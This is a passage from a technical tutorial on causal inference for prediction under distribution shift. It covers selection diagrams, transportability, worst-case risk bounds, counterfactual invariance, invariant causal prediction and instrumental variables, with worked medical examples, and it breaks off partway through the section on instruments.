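We can extend the earlier lung-disease graph, $S \to Y \to X$ (smoking, disease, portable scanner), with an arrow $Y \to B$ to a blood test. At both hospitals, the test is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. As before, the first hospital uses the portable scanner for 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and the second uses it for everyone. We also assume that 30% of patients smoke at the first hospital and 60% at the second.

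The selection diagram therefore has $H \to X$ and $H \to S$. Using smoking as a feature blocks the path $H \to S \to Y$, while using the scanner opens the path $H \to X \leftarrow Y$. Each model in the table predicts whichever diagnosis was more likely at the first hospital, given the model's features.

| Features | Invariant if only scanner use changes | Invariant if the smoking rate changes too | Error at first hospital | Error at second hospital |
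|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Smoking | Yes | Yes | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Blood test | Yes | No | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Scanner | No | No | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Smoking, blood test | Yes | Yes | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| Smoking, scanner | No | No | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| Blood test, scanner | No | No | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| All three | No | No | 5.8% | 11.4% |

The best features to use for the second hospital are smoking and the blood test, one a cause and the other an effect. Using only the causal parents would discard the blood test without making the model more stable. In this example, the parents-only model does worse at the second hospital than the model with all three features, even though the three-feature model relies on the scanner.

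A model's error rate can change even when its set of predictors is invariant. The model that uses smoking and the blood test is wrong on 12% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers at both hospitals, so its overall error rate rises when a larger share of patients smoke.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, use a similar graph for skin cancer, with two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms, one of which changes with skin tone. They give a general rule for graphs without hidden common causes in which the label's own mechanism doesn't shift. The rule starts with every feature, then removes each effect of the label whose mechanism shifts, along with everything downstream of it. The remaining features form the most predictive invariant set.

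### When no feature set is stable

Sometimes every useful feature opens a path to $H$. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives an example in which doctors want to diagnose lung cancer $Y$ from chest pain $C$ and aspirin use $A$. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin, so $H \to A$. Using aspirin as a feature opens the path from $H$ through aspirin and smoking to cancer. Using chest pain also opens this path, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. The only invariant set is the empty one, and a model with no features predicts the same chance of cancer for every patient.

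Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict from an *interventional distribution*, the distribution that would result if somebody set aspirin use by hand. The notation $do(A)$ means deleting the equation for $A$ and fixing its value. This removes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from $H$, and leaves

$$P(Y\,|\,C, do(A)) \propto P(Y)\,P(C\,|\,Y, A).$$

Both factors on the right are the same at every hospital, and source data are enough to estimate them.

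Suppose 9.5% of patients have cancer, and aspirin halves the chance of chest pain, from 80% to 40% in patients with cancer and from 20% to 10% in those without. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the formula gives a $0.095 \times 0.4 / (0.095 \times 0.4 + 0.905 \times 0.1) = 30\%$ chance of cancer. Now suppose 30% of patients smoke, and cancer affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. If the source hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, the true chance for this patient is 40%, because taking aspirin is a sign of smoking there. At a hospital with the reverse policy, it is 22%. The interventional predictor gives 30% at both hospitals, which is wrong but closer to the true probability than the other hospital's figure would be.

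The general procedure has three steps:

1. Mark every variable whose mechanism may shift.
2. For every subset of the other features, use a known algorithm to check whether source data determine the interventional distribution in which the marked variables are fixed.
3. Fit each distribution that passes, and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data.

If no subset passes, no stable predictor of this kind exists. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the search is practical only for small graphs.

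When the label's own mechanism shifts, no feature set is invariant, but the method can still return an answer by dropping $P(Y)$ and using $P(C|Y,A)$ alone. For the patient above, this gives $0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 80\%$, as if half of all patients had cancer. An analyst shouldn't report that as a probability without first weighting the likelihoods by the new hospital's cancer rate.

In simulations, the interventional predictor's error stayed low when the prescription policy changed a lot, but ordinary regression did better when the policy was close to the source policies. Subbaswamy and colleagues also predicted bicycle rentals in one season from data on the other three, using a graph they had to guess. Their method had the lowest error in three of eight tests and beat ordinary regression in four. In one of the other four, its squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression.

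A quantity is *transportable* if the selection diagram and the available data from both populations determine it uniquely. This is identifiability extended to two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim developed the idea for treatment effects. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want the treatment's effect in New York, where some characteristic $Z$ has a different distribution. If $Z$ is age, they should reweight the Los Angeles results:

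$$P^*(y\,|\,do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\,|\,do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 40% of people with low $Z$ and 20% of people with high $Z$, and that half of the people in Los Angeles have high $Z$, compared with 80% in New York. The formula gives a cure rate of 24%, down from 30%. But suppose $Z$ is language skill, which only reflects age, and New Yorkers are no older but acquire the skill earlier. Then the right answer is still 30%. The data are the same in both cases, and only knowledge of what $H$ points to can separate them.

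### Worst-case bounds

Even when the source data and the selection diagram don't determine the target risk, they may still bound it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) introduced *partial transportability*, which means finding the highest target risk possible under any structural causal model that matches the data and the diagram.

We can do this by hand for the lung disease, allowing any smoking rate and any scanner policy. The model with smoking and the blood test has its highest error, 12%, if every patient smokes. The smoking-only model reaches 20%. The model with all three features reaches 28% if everyone smokes and staff use the portable scanner only for healthy patients. In that case, the model misses every sick patient and flags a tenth of the healthy ones. The model with smoking and the scanner could be wrong about everyone.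 A hospital that limits error to 10% couldn't approve any of the four models on these bounds. But if it knows from its records that 60% of patients smoke, it can calculate that the first model's error is exactly 9.2%.

When some causes are hidden, the calculation needs a computer. Jalaldoust and colleagues use the fact that a yes-or-no label can depend on a yes-or-no feature in only four ways: it is always yes, always no, a copy of the feature or its reverse. However complicated the hidden causes are, all that matters is how often they select each of the four and how that choice is related to the feature. The method searches over these probabilities for the highest error, while keeping mechanisms that don't shift the same across populations. For larger problems, neural networks replace the probability tables and share weights wherever a mechanism doesn't shift. If the search stops before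 reaching the maximum, the bound is too low.

In one of their simulations, an effect of the label predicts it better than all of its observed causes do. The label depends on ten observed causes plus hidden noise, so a predictor that uses all ten causes is wrong 20% of the time in every population. A predictor that uses only an effect of the label, produced by a mechanism that never changes, is wrong 3% to 5% of the time. A predictor that adds a shifted feature to the ten causes has error rates of 1% and 4% in the two source populations but 49% in the target.

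Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the worst case to train models. They generate data from the worst population found so far, retrain on it, and repeat until the bound stops falling. They tested this on coloured pictures of digits, where colour matched the label for 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other. An ordinary classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, and two training methods meant to resist such shifts had 90% and 65%. The new method reached 25%, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like, because only the new method received the graph.

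### Counterfactual invariance

For photographs and text, the graph's variables are often not separate columns that an analyst can drop. A camera's colour cast affects every pixel. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, therefore put the requirement on the predictor's output. Let $Z$ be the camera, and $X(z)$ the photograph that camera $z$ would have taken of the same lesion. A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

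$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

Nobody has both photographs of every lesion, so the definition can't be checked directly. But it has consequences for ordinary data, and these depend on whether the problem is *causal* (the inputs cause the label) or *anticausal* (the label causes the inputs).

Diagnosis from a photograph is anticausal. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the photograph that the camera doesn't affect, and this part is related to the camera only through the diagnosis. Conditioning on the diagnosis blocks that path, so $f(X)$ must be independent of $Z$ given $Y$. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of melanomas and 20% of benign lesions with either camera, but half of the lesions photographed with camera A are melanomas and only 10% of those photographed with camera B. It then flags 55% of the lesions from A and 27% of those from B. Forcing the two overall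 rates to be equal would damage a classifier that already ignores the camera.

In Veitch and colleagues' causal example, a model uses a product review's text to predict how many "helpful" votes the review will get, without letting the review's sentiment affect the prediction. Suppose book reviewers are more cheerful than other reviewers and also get more votes. The votes are then a collider between the text and the kind of product, so the model's output should be independent of sentiment overall, though it generally won't be independent among reviews with the same number of votes.

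| Structure | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Label causes inputs | $f(X)$ independent of $Z$ given $Y$ |
| Inputs cause label; a hidden common cause links $Z$ and $Y$ | $f(X)$ independent of $Z$ |
| Inputs cause label; the way the data were selected links $Z$ and $Y$ | $f(X)$ independent of $Z$ given $Y$, if $Z$ has no real bearing on the label |

To train such a predictor, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty for the difference between its output distributions at different values of $Z$, either overall or within each label. Matching these distributions doesn't prove counterfactual invariance, because a classifier could flag the same share of patients with every camera but different patients depending on the camera.

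Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to clinical notes from several sites in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. In one example, a site contributes notes chosen because they are likely to mention substance abuse, and later switches to ordinary notes. A model that has learned to recognise the site's style will then overestimate substance abuse there. They prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor keeps the same risk when the link between site and label changes, as long as the overall label frequencies stay the same. In their tests, removing the link between site and label from the training data was a strong baseline. Both approaches need a record of which site each training note came from.

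### Which risk estimator the graph supports

An analyst can also use d-separation to check which of the earlier risk estimators are justified. Covariate shift holds when the model's inputs d-separate $Y$ from $H$, and label shift holds when $Y$ d-separates the inputs from $H$. Conditional independence given the label holds when $Y$ d-separates the predictors' inputs from one another.

| Graph | Assumption it supports | What would break it |
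|---|---|---|
| Inputs cause the label, and $H$ points only to inputs | Covariate shift | An arrow from $H$ to the label; a hidden common cause of an input and the label |
| The label causes the inputs, and $H$ points only to the label | Label shift | An arrow from $H$ to an input; a shifted cause of both label and inputs |
| The label causes several inputs that have no other connection | Independence given the label | One input affecting another; a shared cause such as a blurred photograph |

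In the lung-disease model, different predictors need different estimators. Covariate shift holds for the predictor that uses smoking and the blood test, so importance weighting gives the correct error of 9.2%. Covariate shift fails for the predictor that uses all three features, and importance weighting gives 16.3% instead of the correct 11.4%. But everyone at the second hospital has a portable scan, so this predictor repeats the blood test's result there, and the blood test satisfies label shift. At that hospital 19.8% of the tests are positive, which implies a disease rate of $(0.198 - 0.1)/0.7 = 14\%$ and an error of $0.14 \times 0.2 + 0.86 \times 0.1 = 11.4\%$.

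Covariate shift can fail even when the arrow runs from the predictor to the disease. Suppose smoking causes the disease, but a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to fall ill. Among smokers, 30% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have the disease. If 80% of smokers at the first hospital carry the gene, 26% of them are sick. At a second hospital, cheaper tobacco has led more people to smoke, and only half of the smokers carry the gene, so 20% are sick. The disease arises in the same way at both hospitals, but covariate shift fails because smoking is a collider between $H$ and the gene.

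The label shift assumption can fail in a similar way when the distribution of a cause such as age changes, if age affects both the risk of melanoma and how the skin looks. Sparse joint shift may still hold in that case, with age as the shifted feature.

Estimators based on agreement are usually unsuitable when the inputs cause the label, because inputs that are independent overall can be dependent given the label. For example, smoking and asbestos exposure may be unrelated in the population, but among patients with lung disease, those who never smoked are more likely to have worked with asbestos.

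Papers use the names of distribution shifts differently, so analysts should check the formulas rather than rely on the names. For example, a table by Tan and colleagues describes label shift as a change that leaves $P(Y|X)$ the same, and a review of clinical prediction models calls an unchanged $P(y|x)$ "no covariate shift".

### Where graphs come from and how errors show

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) began with a search that found 1,761 articles, which led to only 18 on developing clinical models that carry over to new populations. Fewer than half of the 18 used causal knowledge. Ploddi and colleagues say that developers rarely use these methods in practice, and that all the causal ones depend on an accurately specified graph.

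They also describe a proposal to use only causes of the outcome as predictors, on the grounds that the probability of an effect given its cause is the same in every population. They note that this suits prognosis, where doctors predict a disease from risk factors, but not diagnosis, where doctors infer the disease from symptoms. Even for prognosis, the reasoning fails if a new treatment changes how the outcome depends on its causes.

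Doctors usually have to supply the graph, because data alone seldom determine it. The graphs $S \to Y \to B$ and $S \leftarrow Y \to B$ imply only one independence, that smoking $S$ and the blood test $B$ are independent given the disease $Y$. If patients smoked less because they were ill, the second graph would be right, and smoking would stop being a stable predictor once smoking habits changed for other reasons.

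Some errors in the graph show up in labelled source data. The lung-disease graph implies that sick smokers and sick non-smokers test positive equally often. If they don't, the graph is missing an arrow or a hidden common cause.

Unlabelled target data can also help check the graph. If the graph is right, 24% of smokers and 13.5% of non-smokers at the second hospital should test positive. Suppose the shares are 32% and 23%. The laboratory may have adopted a new cut-off that doubles false positives from 10% to 20%, or the disease rate may have risen to 31% among smokers and 19% among non-smokers. Either change would produce these shares. Smoking alone would still be an invariant set if only the cut-off had changed, but no set would be invariant if the disease rates in the two groups had changed. Diagnoses for a random sample of smokers who test positive would distinguish the two explanations,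 because half of them would be sick if the cut-off had changed and 79% if the disease rates had.

An analyst who can't settle on one graph can list the invariant set for each plausible graph and use target labels to choose among them. If the doubt concerns only the blood test, the candidates are smoking alone and smoking with the blood test. Kostin and colleagues studied this choice for linear regression. When source data are plentiful and the inputs haven't shifted too far, the number of target labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the gap in target risk between the best candidate and the others. They prove that no method can reliably match the best candidate with far fewer labels.

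## Finding invariant predictors from several environments

An analyst who can't draw the causal graph may still have labelled data from several hospitals or years. Features that predict the disease in the same way in all of these datasets may also do so at the next hospital.

The label's causal parents should be such a set because the label is generated by $Y = f(\text{parents}, N_Y)$, where the noise $N_Y$ is independent of the parents. An intervention on another variable can change how often each combination of parent values occurs, but it changes neither $f$ nor the distribution of the noise. Among patients with the same parent values, the label therefore has the same distribution as before. In the lung-disease example, a rise in smoking changed the overall disease rate but not the rate among smokers.

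### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this property into a search for the parents, known as *invariant causal prediction*. As Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, describe it, the search has four steps:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test at level $\alpha$ whether the label has the same distribution given those features in every environment.
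3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Return the features that all of these subsets share. If no subset passes, return nothing.

A fast version of step 2 fits one linear regression to the pooled data. A subset fails if the mean or variance of the residuals in one environment differs from the rest by more than sampling error can explain.

Here is an example with one cause and one effect of the label. The feature $X_1$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and

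$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = gY + N_2,$$

where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent noise with variance 1. Environment A has $s^2 = 1$ and $g = 1$, and environment B has $s^2 = 4$ and $g = 0.5$. The table gives the best linear predictor of $Y$ from each subset and its expected squared error.

| Features | Best predictor in A | Error in A | Best predictor in B | Error in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
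| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Fails |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 1 | $X_1$ | 1 | Passes |
| $X_2$ | $0.67X_2$ | 0.67 | $1.11X_2$ | 2.22 | Fails |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | 0.5 | $0.8X_1 + 0.4X_2$ | 0.8 | Fails |

Only $\{X_1\}$ passes, so the method correctly returns $X_1$.

With real data the tests can make mistakes, but the method has a guarantee. If $S^*$ is the true set of parents and $\hat S$ is the output, then

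$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof uses the fact that the output contains only features shared by every accepted subset. If $S^*$ is accepted, the output therefore contains no feature outside $S^*$. A valid test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. When $S^*$ is accepted, mistakes about other subsets can't add a false parent, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets.

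The guarantee relies on these assumptions:

- The label's own equation and noise are the same in every environment. A new treatment at one hospital would violate this.
- No hidden common cause links the label to its parents.
- The test's model is right. For the fast version, this means a linear relationship and roughly normal noise.
- The environments don't depend on the label or its effects. Splitting patients by whether they needed intensive care would violate this.

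The analyst doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments. If the label's equation may have changed in a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset that passes in all but a fixed number of them.

They checked the guarantee in 100 simulated settings. The method made false selections in at most about 5% of runs, while every alternative had an error rate of at least 40% in some settings. The method was less successful at finding all the parents. It did this best in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that uses non-normal noise to infer causal direction.

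### Why the method often returns nothing

If only $g$ differs between the environments and $s^2 = 1$ in both, the variance of $Y$ is 2 in both, so the empty set passes in addition to $\{X_1\}$. These subsets share no features, so the method returns nothing.

This is the right response, at least for normally distributed data. The joint distribution of $X_1$ and $Y$ is the same in both environments, and it would be the same if the arrow ran from $Y$ to $X_1$, with $X_1 = 0.5Y$ plus noise of variance 0.5. In that case $Y$ would have no parents among the features. So when the output is empty, $X_1$ may still affect $Y$, but we can't prove it from these environments.

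If only $s^2$ changes, the method does find the parent, because $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ both pass and share only $X_1$. Changes to the label's causes are generally the informative ones, because changes to its effects only show that those effects aren't parents. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify every parent. Two environments can also be enough if the noise in every feature changes at once. A single environment always gives an empty result, apart from testing errors.

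Small samples also lead to empty outputs. In the original example, the variance of $Y$ is 2 in A and 5 in B. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the fast test would reject the empty set only about 30% of the time with 20 patients per environment, and about 98% of the time with 100. Dividing the same patients into more environments can reveal more parents, but it leaves fewer patients for each comparison.

The output is also empty when no subset passes, which probably means that at least one assumption is false. For example, if the true relationship is curved, the best-fitting line can differ between environments, and a linear test would then reject the true parent. An analyst should report the accepted subsets as well as the features they share, to distinguish this case from one where many subsets pass because the environments are too similar or the samples too small.

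### Curved relationships and many features

For curved relationships, the analyst can fit a flexible regression to the pooled data and compare the residuals between environments. For a yes-or-no label, the analyst can use logistic regression instead. More generally, the analyst can test whether the label is independent of the environment given the features. With only a few categorical features, this means comparing disease rates within each group, such as smokers at one hospital with smokers at another. Flexible tests are less likely to reject the true parents because of a badly chosen curve, but they usually need more data to detect a real difference.

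Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest several shortcuts:

- Start with the smallest subsets, and stop once the accepted ones share no feature, since the output must then be empty.
- Assume a maximum number of parents. With at most three parents among 20 features, only 1,351 subsets remain.
- Select promising features first, using an ordinary regression on the pooled data. If this step misses a parent with probability at most $\alpha$, the guarantee falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$.

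Even when the search is feasible, it can leave many candidate subsets. Peters and colleagues looked for causes of completing a college degree in data on 4,739 American school pupils, comparing pupils who lived near a college with those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 subsets of features, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two features had a clear effect under all 1,565: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree.

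### Predicting the effects of gene deletions

Causal claims are easier to check in yeast, because biologists can delete a gene and measure how the others respond. Peters and colleagues used measurements of 6,170 genes from 160 ordinary samples and from 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. They used each gene's activity in turn as the label and the other genes' activities as features. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other.

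To test the predictions fairly, they divided the deletion strains into three parts and checked each proposed cause on a part that the method hadn't used. They also left out strains that lacked the gene whose activity they were predicting. For each label, they selected ten candidate causes and tested the 176 subsets of up to three. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting the proposed cause moved the other gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its ordinary range.

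The method proposed eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guesses would have been correct 9.2% of the time. At most two of the strongest eight pairs from each competing method were correct.

Eight pairs are very few for a dataset of this size, and the result depended on a strict requirement that the model fit the data well. With a looser requirement, the method proposed 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. Two of the original eight failed the check, even though Peters and colleagues had set the significance level so that the probability of making any false claim should have been at most 1%. Either some assumption was false, perhaps because of curved relationships or hidden causes, or the check misclassified a true effect.

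### What the causal predictor gives up

Knowing the parents doesn't settle which predictor to use. In environment A, the all-feature predictor $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ has a risk of 0.5, while the causal predictor $X_1$ has a risk of 1. Suppose the target has the same $s^2 = 1$ but a different $g$. The error of the all-feature predictor is

$$Y - 0.5X_1 - 0.5X_2 = 0.5(1-g)X_1 + (1-0.5g)N_Y - 0.5N_2,$$

and adding the variances of the three terms gives its risk:

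$$0.25(1-g)^2 + (1-0.5g)^2 + 0.25 = 1.5 - 1.5g + 0.5g^2.$$

The causal predictor's risk is still 1, so the two risks are equal when $g^2 - 3g + 1 = 0$. The causal predictor has lower risk only if $g$ is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62.

| $g$ in the target | All-feature predictor from A | Causal predictor | Best predictor for that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
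| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The effect $X_2$ can be very informative even when its relationship to the label has changed. At $g = -1$, a predictor fitted to the target would have half the causal predictor's risk, but the hospital would need labels to learn that the sign had flipped.

The break-even points also depend on $s^2$. In environment B, where $g$ is 0.5 but $s^2$ is 4, the all-feature predictor fitted in A has a risk of 1.06, slightly higher than the causal predictor's. If the analyst instead fits the all-feature predictor to equal amounts of data from A and B, its risk is 0.54 in A and 0.81 in B. Both are lower than the causal predictor's risk, so an analyst who compared the two predictors on held-out source data would not choose the causal one.

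How much $g$ varies between targets also affects which predictor is better. If $g$ has mean 1 and variance $v$, the all-feature predictor from A has an average risk of $0.5 + 0.5v$, which exceeds the causal predictor's risk of 1 only when $v$ exceeds 1. If the mean is 0, the all-feature predictor's average risk is $1.5 + 0.5v$, which is higher than the causal predictor's for every $v$. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for predictors fitted to several environments, with any number of causes and one effect whose strength varies at random.

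They also prove that the predictor based on an invariant set has the lowest worst-case risk over all targets in which the set remains invariant. In the example, the risk of any predictor that gives weight to $X_2$ grows without limit as $g$ grows, while the risk of $X_1$ stays at 1. This is a strong argument for the causal predictor if $g$ could take any value, but a weak one if $g$ is likely to stay near 1.

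### Searching for predictive sets instead of parents

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues look for any invariant set, whether or not it consists of parents. In the lung-disease example, smoking and the blood test together form an invariant set and predict better than smoking alone. Invariant causal prediction would return only smoking, because smoking is also invariant by itself. An analyst who wants to predict well can therefore use the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out source data.

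But this search loses the protection that taking the shared features provided. Suppose the sources have $s^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 4$, with $g = 1$ in both. The set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passes and has the lowest risk, so the analyst chooses it. If $g$ is $-1$ in a target with $s^2 = 1$, the risk is 3.5. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues separately state the necessary assumption that the set is invariant in the target as well as in the sources. Labelled source data can't test this assumption.

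Low power is also more dangerous here than in invariant causal prediction, where wrongly accepting a subset can only remove features from the output. An analyst searching for the most predictive subset may choose the wrongly accepted one. With 50 patients from each of the original environments A and B, the fast test would reject $\{X_1, X_2\}$ only about 14% of the time, so the analyst would usually choose a set that isn't invariant.

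Unlabelled target data can sometimes expose the problem. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, rank feature sets by source error, then use independence tests on all the data to rule out sets that might not transfer. The method doesn't need a known graph and allows hidden common causes. It assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data follows from d-separation in the graph. It also assumes that independences involving the label carry over from source to target, and that whatever distinguishes the target has no direct effect on the label.

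In the example with $g = 1$ in both sources, the reasoning would go as follows:

1. In the sources, $Y$ differs between environments, but not among patients with the same $X_1$. So the change in environment reaches $Y$ through $X_1$.
2. $X_2$ also differs between environments, but not among patients with the same $Y$. So $X_2$ comes after $Y$.
3. In the unlabelled target, the slope of $X_2$ on $X_1$ is $-1$ instead of 1. Since nothing new acts directly on $Y$, something must act directly on $X_2$.
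4. $X_2$ is therefore unsafe to use, but $X_1$ is safe.

Step 3 depends on the assumption about the label. If the target had $Y = -X_1 + N_Y$ and an unchanged $g = 1$, the features would have the same distribution, but the predictor $X_1$ would have a risk of 5. Magliacane and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong but consider it reasonable for gene deletions, where deleting one gene should directly change only that gene's activity.

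Target labels, if available, can be used to choose between the accepted sets. Kostin and colleagues note that comparing errors on $n$ labels may require a gap in risk of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas their procedure, which combines predictors and gradually eliminates the worse ones, needs a gap of order only $1/n$.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, avoid an all-or-nothing choice of features. For two environments, they choose the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

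$$\tfrac{1}{2}R_+(\beta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}R_\Delta^+(\beta).$$

Here $R_+$ is the sum of the two source risks. The penalty $R_\Delta^+$ grows as $\beta$ moves away from the point where the difference between those risks has zero gradient. The expression equals the worst-case risk over a class of targets that expands as $\gamma$ grows. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary regression on the pooled data.

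A large $\gamma$ doesn't always lead to the causal predictor. For environments A and B, the solution moves from $0.74X_1 + 0.43X_2$ to $0.85X_1 + 0.46X_2$ as $\gamma$ grows, and both predictors have a risk of 2.73 when $g = -1$ and $s^2 = 1$. The solution would approach $X_1$ only if the average product of $X_2$ and the causal residual $Y - X_1$ were the same in both environments, but that average is $g$, which differs between A and B. No value of $\gamma$ extends the worst-case guarantee to the target with $g = -1$.

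### When the label's own equation changes

All of these searches fail if the disease itself has become more common among patients with the same risk factors. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, address this case by requiring only part of the label's distribution to be invariant. For an environment $e$ and a set of features $S$, they write

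$$P(Y^e = y\,|\,X_S^e = x) = \rho_y\left(x, \psi^e(x)\right).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so labelled source data can determine it. The function $\psi^e$ may change, but it doesn't involve the label, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it.

Suppose a new strain of the lung disease affects smokers more often, while the blood test still detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. If the share of smokers who test positive, $\psi^e$, is 52% at the new hospital, then $(0.52 - 0.1)/(0.8 - 0.1) = 60\%$ of its smokers are sick. A predictor based on smoking alone should now diagnose every smoker as sick, and it will be wrong about 40% of them. If it still used the old disease rate of 20%, it would diagnose them all as healthy and be wrong about 60%.

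This is the label-shift calculation within each group of patients, much as in sparse joint shift. Chen and colleagues used that assumption to estimate the risk of an existing classifier, whereas Goddard and Xiang build a new one. Goddard and Xiang's method also assumes less, since only the average of each chosen effect given the label and $S$ must be invariant, not its whole distribution.

With $L$ possible diagnoses, the method needs $L-1$ effects of the label, $X_C$, whose mechanisms don't shift. Let $p(x)$ be the list of class probabilities at $x$, and let column $y$ of the matrix $V(x)$ contain the average effects in class $y$, followed by a 1. Then

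$$\begin{bmatrix} E[X_C\,|\,X_S = x] \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = V(x)\,p(x),$$

and inverting $V(x)$ gives the probabilities. The set $S$ must include every other direct cause of the chosen effects, and it can't include any effect of the label. As with a nearly singular confusion matrix, the estimates are unreliable if the effects barely differ between classes.

The analyst rarely knows which features belong in $C$ and $S$, so Goddard and Xiang's algorithm searches for them:

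1. For each candidate pair $(C, S)$, estimate the average effects in each class from the pooled source data.
2. Estimate $E[X_C\,|\,X_S]$ from the unlabelled target data, and solve for the class probabilities.
3. Estimate the target risk as the average probability that the most likely class is wrong.
4. Add a penalty if the residuals of the effects have different means in different source environments.
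5. Choose the pair with the lowest total.

The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of features, and for long lists Goddard and Xiang suggest random or greedy searches.

The penalty can't detect an effect whose mechanism changes only in the target. If the disease rate among smokers were still 20% but the blood test now wrongly flagged 45% of healthy people, 52% of smokers would again test positive. The method would diagnose all smokers as sick and estimate an error rate of 40%, when the actual rate would be 80%.

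In simulations with two classes and one unshifted effect, the method's accuracy was about 95%, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for an earlier invariance method. The simulations favoured the new method because they satisfied its assumptions and because the label's relationship to its causes was reversed or much weaker in the target.

Goddard and Xiang also used a physical experiment in which sensors measure light from an adjustable lamp. The task was to tell whether the lamp's green brightness was low, medium or high, and each environment limited the brightness to a different range. The neural-network version of their method was the most accurate whichever environment was the target. Ordinary classifiers averaged at most about 50% accuracy when the target was the low or high range and 25% when it was the medium one. This setup is close to label shift because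 the lamp's brightness changed but the sensors didn't. The comparison didn't include a label-shift correction, so it doesn't show whether the more complicated search was necessary.

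## Handling hidden common causes with instruments

Invariant causal prediction assumes that no hidden common cause links the label to its parents. Medical records often violate this assumption. Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, and both the drug and the illness raise the level of a liver enzyme. If nobody records how sick each patient was, severity is a hidden common cause of dose and enzyme level.

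Let $H$ be the severity of the illness. Let $Z$ be the prescribing habit of the doctor on duty, since some doctors give higher doses than others to the same patient. Both have mean zero and variance 1, and they are independent because the rota doesn't depend on who is ill. The dose $X$ and the enzyme level $Y$, measured from their averages, are

$$X = Z + H, \qquad Y = X + 2H.$$

Raising a patient's dose by one unit raises the enzyme level by one unit, so the causal slope is 1.

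### Why least squares finds the wrong slope

The formula $w = E[xy]/E[x^2]$ from the first section recovers the true slope if the noise averages zero at every value of $x$. That condition fails here because the noise is $2H$ and patients on high doses tend to be sicker. Least squares gives $E[XY]/E[X^2] = 4/2 = 2$, twice the causal slope. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

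For predicting at the source hospital, though, 2 is the right slope. A predictor $bX$ has the error $Y - bX = (1-b)Z + (3-b)H$, so its risk is

$$R(b) = (1-b)^2\,\text{Var}(Z) + (3-b)^2.$$

At the source, the risk is 2 for the least-squares slope and 4 for the causal slope. Suppose doctors at a new hospital differ more in their habits, so the variance of $Z$ is 9. The risk of the least-squares slope rises to 10 there, while the risk of the causal slope stays at 4. A high dose is now weaker evidence of severe illness, so the covariate shift assumption no longer holds, as in the earlier example of smoking and a hidden gene.

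With labelled data from enough patients at both hospitals, invariant causal prediction would reject every set of features. It would reject the empty set because the variance of $Y$ rises from 10 to 18, and $\{X\}$ because the best slope on $X$ falls from 2 to 1.2.

### What an instrument adds

An *instrument* is a variable that moves the feature without being tied to the hidden causes. It must meet three conditions:

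- *Relevance*: it is correlated with the feature. Doctors' habits affect the dose.
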